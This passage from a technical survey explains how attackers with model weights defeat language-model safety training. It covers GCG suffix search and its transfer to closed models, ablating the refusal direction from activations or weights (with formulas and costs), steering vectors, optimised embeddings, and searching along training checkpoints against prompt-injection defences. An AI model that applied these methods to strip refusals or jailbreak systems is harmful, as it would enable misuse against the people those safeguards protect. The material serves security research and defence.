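The attacker estimates the effect of replacing a token by subtracting the old token's entry in gⱼ from the new token's. One forward and one backward pass through the model give him this estimate for every token at every position.

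The estimate is only approximate because the loss is not a linear function of the one-hot vectors, and replacing a whole token is a large step. *TAO-Attack* (2026) notes that the estimate also multiplies how well a step lines up with the gradient by the step's length, so a long step in a poor direction can outrank a short step in a good one. One would also expect a linear estimate to be least reliable for long steps.

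GCG therefore uses the estimates only to choose which substitutions to test. It samples candidates from the substitutions with the best estimates, runs the model on each, and keeps the one with the lowest true loss. Then it computes a new gradient and repeats the process. According to *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024), testing the candidates takes up most of GCG's running time.

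Suppose the current loss is 2.0 and the attacker is considering three substitutions, with invented numbers:

| Substitution | Estimated change | Estimated loss | True loss | True probability of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 2.0 | 14% |
| P | −0.9 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 12% |
| Q | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 25% |
| R | +0.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 10% |

P has the best estimate, but it makes the opening less likely than before, so an attacker who relied on the estimates alone would choose P and end up with a worse suffix. GCG tries P and Q on the model and keeps Q. The gradient still helped by ranking R last, so two trials were enough to find the best of the three. A search that changes one token at a time can miss a better suffix that differs in several tokens, if each change raises the loss on its own.

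### What the search takes from the weights

GCG needs the weights to compute both the gradient and the true loss of each candidate. Several experiments suggest that the true loss matters more. Pandya and colleagues studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that a model is processing for someone else. On 50 tasks, they compared GCG with an otherwise identical version that drew its candidates at random. Averaged over several runs, neither did noticeably better. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) repeated the comparison on a model that uses tools such as email. Random candidates succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient-guided ones about 25%.

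The gradient did help in a larger comparison in *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026). The study gave 14 search methods the same computing budget on four open models, including Gemma 4 from 2026, and ranked them by the loss they reached. The best method, a variant of GCG, had an average rank of about 3. Replacing its gradient with random numbers worsened its average rank to about 5, a statistically significant difference. But GCG itself averaged only about 4.5, so the variant nearly matched it without a gradient.

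A search with random candidates needs the probability of the chosen opening and nothing else from inside the model, so grey-box access could be enough for it. Someone with the weights can also test as many suffixes as his hardware allows without anyone noticing. (A version that also uses checkpoints from training needs files that an ordinary release doesn't include.)

### Results in 2023 and since

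Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two tasks, getting a model to produce an exact harmful sentence and getting it to make a reasonable attempt at a harmful request. They compared GCG with AutoPrompt, an earlier optimiser. The main difference is that AutoPrompt chooses in advance which position to change at each step, while GCG considers all positions.

| | Vicuna-7B, exact sentence | Vicuna-7B, request | Llama-2-7B-Chat, exact sentence | Llama-2-7B-Chat, request |
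|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 3% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 57% | 56% |

GCG was much better at making the model produce exact sentences, which shows that it was the better optimiser. This advantage mattered little for harmful requests to Vicuna, an early open chat model, because either method could get past its refusals.

They also searched for a single suffix that works on many requests, by minimizing the total loss over 25 of them. On 100 new requests, this suffix succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and 84% against Llama 2. Searching for a separate suffix for each request succeeded only 56% of the time on Llama 2. The sets of requests were different, but the gap suggests that many of the separate searches missed a suffix that would have worked.

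Results on newer open models vary with the effort put into the search. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) got harmful answers from the small Qwen2.5-0.5B in 63% of attempts and from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in 4%, or 12% for requests to write code. They kept the search short to save computing time, so the low figures may be due as much to the weak search as to the model's resistance. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new search methods and tested them on a safety classifier that OpenAI released openly in 2025. Existing methods got past it less than half the time, and the best new one succeeded 80% of the time.

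### Transfer from open to closed models

Suffixes found on an open model can also work against a closed one. Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes on versions of two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then added them to 388 harmful requests sent to closed models. The last column counts an attack as successful if any of several suffixes worked.

| Closed model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of several suffixes |
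|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The weights of one model therefore contain information about the weaknesses of another. How much probably depends on how the two models are related. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and Zou and colleagues suggest that this is why suffixes optimized on Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5. They also found that searching for too long made transfer worse, presumably because the suffix overfit the models it was optimized on.

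Later work supports the idea that related models share weaknesses. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer between models whose internal representations are similar. Training a model on the target's answers to harmless questions also improved transfer, so an outsider may be able to build a better stand-in without sending the target any suspicious requests. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models. The suffixes that transferred best pushed the model's activations furthest from the refusal direction, the direction along which activations for refused and answered requests differ on average. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on the less guarded Qwen 2.5 than suffixes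 made on Qwen 2.5 did on Llama 3.2.

The closest relationship is between a public model and a company's retrained version of it. *One Leak Away* (2025) used the public model's internal representations to predict which jailbreaks would work on a retrained version that the researchers had held back. For models derived from Llama 2, the predictions were right at least about 75% of the time. If a company builds its customer-service assistant by retraining downloaded weights, the original weights can still help an outsider attack the assistant.

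Transfer between unrelated models is hard to predict. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) made GCG suffixes on Llama 2, where they succeeded 43.7% of the time. The same suffixes succeeded 79% of the time on Mistral-7B, 44.8% on Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and only 5.8% on Gemma-7B, an older open Google model. Hofer and colleagues tried prompt injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B on other models. The injections succeeded 22–36% of the time on larger Qwen3 models, at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and under 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Prompt injection is a different task from getting past refusals, so the two sets of figures don't contradict each other. An outsider can't count on transfer to a closed model, but trying it takes little effort.

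### A compliant opening and a useful answer

GCG maximises the probability of an opening, but the attacker wants what comes after it. His chance of getting a useful answer that begins with y* is

P(opening) × P(useful answer, given the opening)

The suffix affects both the probability of the opening and the probability that a reply with that opening is useful, but the search measures only the first. Suppose a suffix produces the opening 20% of the time, and half of those replies are useful, for a success rate of 10%. If the search then finds a suffix that produces the opening 90% of the time, but only 5% of those replies are useful, the loss falls from 1.6 to 0.1 even though the success rate drops to 4.5%.

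In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) labelled by hand the results of 800 GCG attacks on three generations of Llama and on Gemma 2, counting a reply as a success only if it was complete, realistic and on topic. About 90% of the attacks failed. Suffixes with a lower loss led to fewer refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful answers, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. Gemma 2 rarely refused outright, but it usually began as the attacker wanted and then gave nothing useful. Zhu and colleagues also wrote the target opening into the model's reply themselves, which is equivalent to a search that reaches a loss of zero. Most attacks still failed, so the search objective itself was wrong for these models.

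In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), suffixes made two Qwen2.5 models comply, but their answers were about Marvel characters or fitness. These answers scored below 0.05 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B. Zou and colleagues had tried to prevent such changes of subject by making the opening of the response restate the request.

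Published success rates depend heavily on how researchers judge the replies. When Tan and colleagues counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, attacks on Qwen2.5-0.5B succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 63% when another language model judged the content. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the success rate against Gemma 2 was up to nearly 40% with automated judges but 10% with hand labelling.

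The objective that would match the attacker's aim is

−log Σ p_θ(y | x, s), summed over every useful answer y

An attacker with the weights can compute the probability of any single answer, but there are far too many useful answers to add up. He has to optimize a substitute, usually the probability of a standard opening to the answer, and the choice of substitute can matter more than the quality of the search. Zhu and colleagues replaced the standard opening with ones chosen for each model, which the model could easily produce and which tended to lead to full answers. GCG's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 16% to 70%. Ben-Tov and Sharif likewise concluded from tests on Gemma 3 that the usual opening is "itself a bottleneck." A developer who had tested Llama 3 with only the standard objective before release would have seen most attacks fail and thought the model much safer than it was.

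## Removing the refusal direction and perturbing activations

An operator can interfere with the computation that produces a model's refusals instead of searching for a suffix. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In all of them, refusal depended largely on one direction in the model's activations. Removing that direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

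### A difference of two averages

As a language model processes a token, it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which is typically thousands of numbers long. Each layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the vector after the end of the request, when the reply was about to begin. They then subtracted one average from the other:

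d = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

r = d / ‖d‖

The refusal direction r is d scaled to length 1. Each layer yields a different candidate for r, and the one that worked best on a separate set of requests was kept. The calculation needs no gradients or examples of harmful answers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations have only two components and average (1, 1) for harmless requests and (4, 5) for harmful ones. Then d = (3, 4), which has length 5, and r = (0.6, 0.8).

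### Taking the direction out

Directional ablation replaces each activation x with

x′ = x − (r · x) r

The dot product r · x measures how far x extends along r, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. For x = (3, 1):

1. r · x = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6
2. (r · x) r = (1.56, 2.08)
3. x′ = (3, 1) − (1.56, 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08)

The result has no component along r, since 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0. Everything at right angles to r is unchanged. This leaves only half the dimensions of a two-component activation, but nearly all the dimensions of one with thousands of components.

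Arditi and colleagues applied the formula at every layer and every token so that later layers couldn't restore the direction. The share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B answered with a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of replies that a safety classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. Some of those safe replies weren't refusals. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama 3 70B explained that it is round.

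An operator can get the same effect by editing the weights once. Every matrix W that adds to the residual stream becomes

W′ = W − r rᵀ W

The output of W is a weighted sum of its columns, and the edit removes the component along r from each column, just as ablation removes it from x. A column (3, 1) becomes (1.44, −1.08). The two methods are equivalent because if x has no component along r and a layer adds Wu to it, ablating the sum gives x + Wu − r(r · Wu), which equals x + W′u. The edit also covers the embedding table that starts the stream, so the component along r is zero at the beginning and stays zero after every layer.

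The edited model runs like any other set of weights. Arditi and colleagues estimate that editing a 70-billion-parameter model costs under $5 in computing. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by less than 1% on average.

On a set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B complied 79% of the time. GCG matched this rate but had to search for a new suffix for each request. With its default instructions, which tell it to be safe, the edited Llama 2 7B complied 23% of the time, against 35% for GCG. Without those instructions, it complied 80% of the time. The 80% figure is the relevant one for an operator, who can delete the instructions.

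### Random directions and harmless requests

The natural control for removing r is to remove a random direction, because removing any direction might damage the model enough to disrupt its refusals. A drop in refusals therefore doesn't prove on its own that r has anything to do with refusing. A random direction with thousands of components is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to r. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a related direction for declining to answer in Qwen3-4B, and measured a cosine within about 0.02 of zero between that direction and random ones. Adding random directions had no clear effect on how often the model declined.

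Arditi and colleagues didn't ablate random directions, but *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing up to ten of them didn't change the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B. In the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B, removing random directions raised compliance with harmful requests from 22% to 45%, while removing the refusal direction raised it to 80%. Some of the refusal direction's effect in that model may therefore be general damage.

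The opposite experiment adds d to the activations on harmless requests. With d added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. It also refused to list verbs in the present continuous, calling this illegal and unethical. These refusals suggest that the direction causes refusal rather than merely accompanying it. Ablation also does not work by blocking certain words, since an edited Llama 3 8B could still write out a refusal when asked to repeat one.

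The refusal direction, r, also helps explain why suffix search works. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix lowered the activations' similarity to r to about the level for harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. With the adversarial suffix, the parts of the model that contributed most to r shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. They studied only one suffix on one small model, but Ball and colleagues' results on transferable suffixes also support this explanation.

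### Adding vectors and optimising embeddings

Ablation is one of several ways to change a model's activations while it runs. Another is to add a steering vector, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines as a direction that shifts outputs towards some behaviour when scaled and added to an activation:

x′ = x + αv

To suppress refusals, an operator can subtract d, the difference between the two averages. The invented numbers from above show how this differs from ablation:

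| | Harmless average | Harmful average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (4, 5) |
| After subtracting d | (−2, −3) | (1, 1) |
| After ablation | (0.16, −0.12) | (0.16, −0.12) |

Subtracting the refusal direction moves the average activation for harmful prompts exactly to where the average for harmless prompts was, but it also moves the harmless average to a region the model's activations rarely occupy. Ablating the direction brings the two averages together. Arditi and colleagues found that both methods removed refusals about equally well, but that subtraction impaired the model more on ordinary text. Llama 3 8B's loss on its own typical answers rose from 0.195 to 0.441 with subtraction and to 0.213 with ablation.

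Ablation sometimes does more damage. In the example, harmless activations normally have a component of 1.4 along r, and ablation sets it to zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the resulting activation may not be meaningful to the model, and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle, produced nonsense after ablation.

A third method changes the input. An operator can skip the tokens and supply embedding vectors of his own. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, kept the weights fixed and looked for the vectors e that minimise

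L(e) = −log p_θ(y* | x, e)

This attack has the same objective as GCG but optimises vectors instead of a suffix of tokens. The objective is much easier to minimise this way because vectors, unlike tokens, can change in small steps. Schwinn and colleagues report successful attacks orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. Attacks on individual requests succeeded at least 99.4% of the time on every model, when a request counted as answered if any attempt during the search succeeded. Vectors optimised on half of the requests also worked on nearly all the others.

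Counting any success is fair for an operator, who can try as often as they like. But an attack counted as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrases, and that test overstated the success of GCG in Tan and colleagues' experiments. (A separate classifier did find the replies significantly more toxic for most models.) Schwinn and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The optimised vectors recovered significantly more about the books than direct questions did.

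### Reading the model and writing to it

These attacks need different kinds of access:

| Attack | Reads gradients | Reads activations | Writes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix search (GCG) | yes | no | nothing; it supplies text |
| Optimised embeddings | yes | no | input vectors |
| Adding a vector | no | yes | activations |
| Directional ablation | no | yes | activations or weights |

Suffix search depends on gradients less than the table suggests, since versions that chose candidates at random did nearly as well in some tests. An outsider can type the resulting suffix into someone else's service, whereas the other three methods require control of the machine that runs the model.

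If a company ran a model itself but gave customers every activation and gradient, a customer could calculate r exactly but couldn't subtract it from the model's activations or weights. He could only search for text that has a similar effect. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tried this by adding a term to GCG's loss that rewards suffixes for suppressing a chosen refusal direction. The suffixes got past the model's refusals 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did. So, at least in that case, observation alone was enough to bypass some refusals, but each suffix required a search.

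An operator who ablates the refusal direction observes the developer's θ and also replaces it with his own θ′. The leader-follower game can still represent this if the option set A includes edits to the model. Much of the operator's advantage then comes from being able to make those edits, and a defender who worried only about what he can see would miss this advantage. He needs to make the edit only once, and less skilled attackers can then use θ′ too.

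### More than one direction

The title of Arditi and colleagues' paper claims more than their experiments established, because removing r stops most refusals but other directions might do the same. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradients to search for such directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. In every model they tested, they found cones with up to five dimensions in which directions throughout the cone control refusal. A cone is the set of all combinations λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ of basis directions with no negative λ. As the cones grew, more of the sampled directions worked badly.

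Wollschläger and colleagues found that even when two directions were at right angles, ablating one could weaken the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if ablating either one left the activations' similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions approximately met this standard while still suppressing refusals far better than random ones. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together worked better than ablating the difference of averages. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* likewise reports a success rate of 65% for the difference of averages and 96% for the best set of five directions in Qwen2.5 7B.

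Models also refuse requests for reasons other than safety, such as when a question is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any of the 11 raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for more details. Ablation was more selective, since removing the safety direction ended most safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30–50% on incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported requests.

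A model that stops refusing may still not comply. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), removing some components of the refusal direction from Gemma 2 9B reduced outright refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%, but 15% of the replies now changed the subject or softened the framing. Counting refusal phrases would have put the attack's success rate at 25%, but at most 10% of replies neither refused, changed the subject, nor softened the framing.

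None of this gives a developer much protection, because an operator who can remove one direction can remove several. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, found that the effect persists in a 320-billion-parameter model, although some refusals about violence, sexual content and hate survived every edit they tried. Newer open models are not uniformly more resistant than older ones, according to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026).

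### Judging harm and refusing

The averages used to compute r come from harmful and harmless requests, so r could represent harm as easily as refusal, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledged. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Steering a model along the harmfulness direction could make it treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's assessment of the instruction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in different languages, the harmfulness signal came from the end of the instruction and the refusal signal from the tokens after it.

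Other researchers have partly confirmed this. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a defence that ties the two directions together, found similar gaps between them in five model families. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the steering test and flipped 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgments. An initial effect in Llama 3.1 8B disappeared in a stricter version of the test with a random control.

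If recognizing harm and refusing are separate, an edited model may still represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites one study in which a harm direction survived the removal of refusals and another in which effective jailbreaks suppressed the model's representation of harm. A surviving harm signal could help a company that monitors its own deployment, but it does not stop an operator of the edited model, since he has no reason to monitor himself.

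### Side effects of ablation

Arditi and colleagues found one consistent side effect, a drop of 1 to 6 points in all 13 models on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which a model without refusals might well answer differently. But Wollschläger and colleagues reduced the drop by 40% on average by looking for directions that left harmless answers unchanged, so part of it came from a crude estimate of the direction.

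"Abliteration" is the popular name for editing the refusal direction out of a model's weights. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for its side effects in a task unrelated to refusal. Two models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, and an edited version of each predicted whether 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks, making 21,600 predictions in all. The original models never refused, so any difference between the versions was a side effect.

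| Change after editing | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that a stock would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.7 → 2.7 | 3.5 → 1.3 |

Both edited models were more optimistic and used fewer words of doubt than the unedited ones, but their stated confidence moved in opposite directions. None of the four versions showed skill at picking stocks. Fafuła compared the edited models only with the unedited ones, so we can't tell whether removing refusal caused the optimism or whether other edits of similar size would have too. The word counts are also exploratory, because Fafuła finalized the word list after the run. Someone who wants a model to act for him can still expect the edited version to differ from the original in more than its refusals, but none of these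 differences looks large enough to deter an attacker.

### Does easy removal mean shallow training?

People often conclude from results like these that safety training is shallow, a word with at least two meanings. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) uses it to mean that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The paper also found that making a model without safety training begin its replies with a refusal made it about as safe as a safety-trained one. Reblitz-Richardson uses the word for a thin control on top of a model's much richer understanding of right and wrong.

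Several results support the second description. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) silenced 0.1% of the activations in one type of layer. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 86% to 18% in Llama 3.1 70B, and the answers stayed coherent. Qwen2.5-3B, however, still refused 58% of the time. In OLMo-3, whose developers publish checkpoints, Reblitz-Richardson found that a representation of moral content formed before safety training and survived it. Ablating the refusal direction ended the model's refusals but lowered its accuracy on moral judgments only from 75% to 73%. But the model had refused only 25% of the test requests before the ablation, so there was little refusal to remove.

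But ease of removal is weak evidence about what a refusal depends on, because a refusal that draws on many features of a request may still be easy to disable at a single later step. To test what refusals depend on, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched pairs of requests and measured how much of the difference in behaviour transferred. In OLMo-3, swapping 16 directions of moral content transferred 66% of the effect on moral judgment but only 24% of the effect on refusal, which suggests that its refusals respond to a narrow cue of harm. (With 42 pairs, a related test of the difference wasn't statistically significant.) In Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 79% and 85%, so its refusals seem to draw on moral content broadly.

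The evidence also conflicts on whether safety training builds the refusal direction from scratch. Arditi and colleagues found that the directions they took from four chat models already separated harmful from harmless requests in the corresponding base models. Reblitz-Richardson calculated a direction in the base version of OLMo-3 and compared it with the one in the finished model. The cosine similarity was only 0.155, which is more than chance but far from a match. Both findings could be right, since a direction can separate two groups of requests without being the one along which they differ most. The two studies also used different models.

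*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides some evidence against the claim in its first meaning. Reinserting the marker that opens the model's turn partway through a harmful reply triggered stronger refusals than checking the prompt alone. The model evidently still had information about the harm well after the first few tokens, even though it had gone on answering. Training can also move the safety signal, as *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports for a model that assesses each request before it replies.

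A broader basis for refusal would protect against an operator only if removing the refusals also damaged something he wanted to keep. Llama 3.1 8B comes closest to this in Reblitz-Richardson's tests. Ablating its refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. But an attacker who wants help with a crime would presumably care little about this loss of accuracy.

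## What the weights leave unseen: training history and the deployed system

Suffix search and directional ablation need little besides the weights. A release normally leaves out the training history, including the training data, the reward signals that scored the model's answers, the intermediate checkpoints and most internal test results. A company that deploys the model may also add instructions and filters that are not in the download. The observation condition requires the attacker to see what the defender chose, so it matters whether these missing pieces would help him.

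### What developers withhold

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual rating of how much AI developers disclose, gave companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added new measures and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones overall. Yet Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, all prominent publishers of weights, finished in the bottom half.

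One exception is the research institute Ai2, which published the full training mixture of its OLMo 2 models along with the weights. Much of the research on training history relies on models like these.

### Why history is worthless to an unlimited attacker

Let h stand for everything that happened in training. For an operator attacking his own copy,

P(success | θ, a, h) = P(success | θ, a)

Two training histories that end in the same weights θ produce the same model, which gives the same probabilities for every input. Once an attacker has θ, learning the training history h can't change the chance that a given attack works, or which attack is best. Statisticians would call θ sufficient. *Functional Homotopy* (2024), a paper on jailbreak search, likewise writes the attacker's objective as a function F(p, x) of the model's parameters p and the input x, with no term for how the parameters were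 produced.

An attacker who could try every a would therefore gain nothing from the history. He would even find the trigger for a behaviour that someone had hidden in the weights. (History might still tell him how far to trust an answer, for instance if the developer had deliberately trained the model on false information about weapons.)

Real attackers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible attacks. Suppose two attackers have the same weights θ and the same computing budget, but only one knows the training history h. The best possible attack is the same for both, but the argument doesn't establish how close each will get to it. The attacker who knows h may do much better if it helps them decide where to start looking.

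### Searching along the training path

In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) tested this with training checkpoints, though they studied prompt injection rather than refusal. In the main experiment, the data the model was processing contained a planted instruction to print a fixed word, and the attack counted as successful if the reply began with that word.

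They studied two defences that retrain a model to ignore such instructions. StruQ uses ordinary fine-tuning, and SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation, with the answer to the user's request as the better response. Either way, training produces a series of checkpoints

θ₀ → θ₁ → … → θ_C

from the undefended model θ₀ to the finished one θ_C. Yang and colleagues first searched for a suffix that worked on θ₀, which is easy. They then used it as the starting point for a search on a slightly later checkpoint, and continued in this way until they reached θ_C. The search algorithm at each stage was ordinary GCG. For comparison, they ran GCG directly on θ_C, once at its usual length and once with as many steps as the search along the checkpoints had used.

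| Defence and model | GCG on final weights | GCG on final weights, equal effort | GCG along the checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecAlign, Llama-3-8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign, Mistral-7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign, Qwen2-1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |
| StruQ, Llama-3-8B | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ, Mistral-7B | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| StruQ, Qwen2-1.5B | 48% | 52% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 50 cases. The equal-effort column rules out longer searching as the explanation for the gain from following the checkpoints. Starting from a suffix that had already worked on a different case didn't account for the result either, since on the Llama model with SecAlign it raised GCG's success rate only from 6% to 16%. Three published improvements to GCG reached between 2% and 16% on the same model. A gradient-free search method also benefited from following the checkpoints, with its success rate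 rising from 0% to 80% on 20 cases.

Yang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so a suffix that works on one is probably close to a suffix that works on the next. A search on θ_C that starts from meaningless text does not begin near a working suffix, and its chance of success stays near zero however long it runs. They call this argument a heuristic, and it assumes that the best suffix changes gradually with the weights, which can only be roughly true of text. Their attention measurements fit the explanation. As the search moved along the checkpoints, its suffixes drew more and more of the finished model's attention away from the user's request and towards the planted instruction.

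The spacing of the checkpoints also mattered. Across 20 cases, the search succeeded every time with 64 well-chosen checkpoints, 45% of the time with 12, and 20% of the time with 5.

This is consistent with the sufficiency argument. The suffixes that worked on θ_C would have worked no matter who found them or how, so the weaknesses were in the final weights, and the training history only made them easier to find. The best-response condition fails here, because an attacker who sees θ_C perfectly and runs the standard search finds an attack in 12% of cases, while one exists in at least 88%.

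The SecAlign paper reported a 0% success rate for GCG against its Llama model. Yang and colleagues got 6% with the same search and traced the difference to code that optimised the suffix in one prompt format and tested it in another. A developer has every checkpoint from her own training run, so she could have run the stronger search before release. Yang and colleagues consider the resources it needs comparable to those for standard tests.

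The evidence on refusals is more limited. In a small test on a version of Llama-3-8B trained to refuse harmful requests, following the checkpoints raised the success rate from 56% to 68%. Any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but a score for how fully the replies answered the request also rose, from 0.34 to 0.50 on a 0-to-1 scale. The ordinary search already did well against this model, which left less room for improvement than with SecAlign.

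### Publishing both versions

Attackers rarely have a developer's checkpoints, but they often have the two ends of the path. Given the undefended weights θ₀ and the defended weights θ_C, anyone can compute points on the straight line between them:

θ(t) = (1 − t) θ₀ + t θ_C, for t from 0 to 1

Yang and colleagues made 51 such models for Llama-3-8B with SecAlign and searched along them as if they were checkpoints. The search succeeded in 18 of 20 cases (90%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is 69.9% to 97.2%, but even its lower end is far above the 12% that GCG achieved on the final weights alone. In this experiment, having the real checkpoints would have added little to having the two endpoints.

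A developer who publishes both versions should therefore assume that attackers can search along the path between them. An operator who wants a model without the defence can run θ₀ and needs no suffix. An outsider has to get past the defended model, θ_C, and θ₀ helps him find text that works on it.

Withholding θ₀ is often impossible because it is already public, as Llama-3-8B was before its SecAlign training. It also wouldn't stop a determined attacker, who can make a weak model himself. *Functional Homotopy* describes training a safety-trained model to comply with harmful requests, saving the intermediate weights, and then searching for a suffix while moving back towards the released model. On 200 harmful requests, this method succeeded 76.5% of the time against Llama 3 8B and 99.5% against Llama 2 7B, compared with 59% and 63.5% for GCG. Its attacks chose token substitutions at random,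 without gradients. These results concern refusals, so they partly fill the gap left by Yang and colleagues' small test.

It is unknown how well interpolation works for a whole safety-training process. SecAlign makes a narrow change to a model that already follows instructions. The path from a pretrained model to a finished chat model is much longer, and a straight line between the two may pass through models that work poorly as either.

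Having both versions also lets an attacker reconstruct some of what the developer did. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run a model and its fine-tuned version on ordinary web text and record, for each token v in context x,

Δᵥ(x) = ℓᵥ(x) after fine-tuning − ℓᵥ(x) before fine-tuning

where ℓᵥ is the logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. Tokens that often rise the most point to the subject of the fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking, for example, gives more weight to the word "cake" even in unrelated text. On models with deliberately planted biases, one pass turned up tokens related to about a third of them. An attacker could use the same comparison to guess which topics safety training covered and which it missed, though Kocher and colleagues didn't test it for that.

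Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, look for a substitute for the training data. From a large collection of public text, their method picks passages on which a training step would move the original model towards the fine-tuned one. For a model that sorts news articles by subject, 1,000 passages chosen this way trained a new model to 80% accuracy, compared with about 65% for random passages and 88% for the real data. The method worked less well on film reviews, reaching 64%, compared with 55% for random passages and 81% for the real data. The selected texts hardly resembled the real ones more than random texts did, so the method found data with a similar effect rather than recovering the developer's data. The models were small, and none of the tasks involved refusals.

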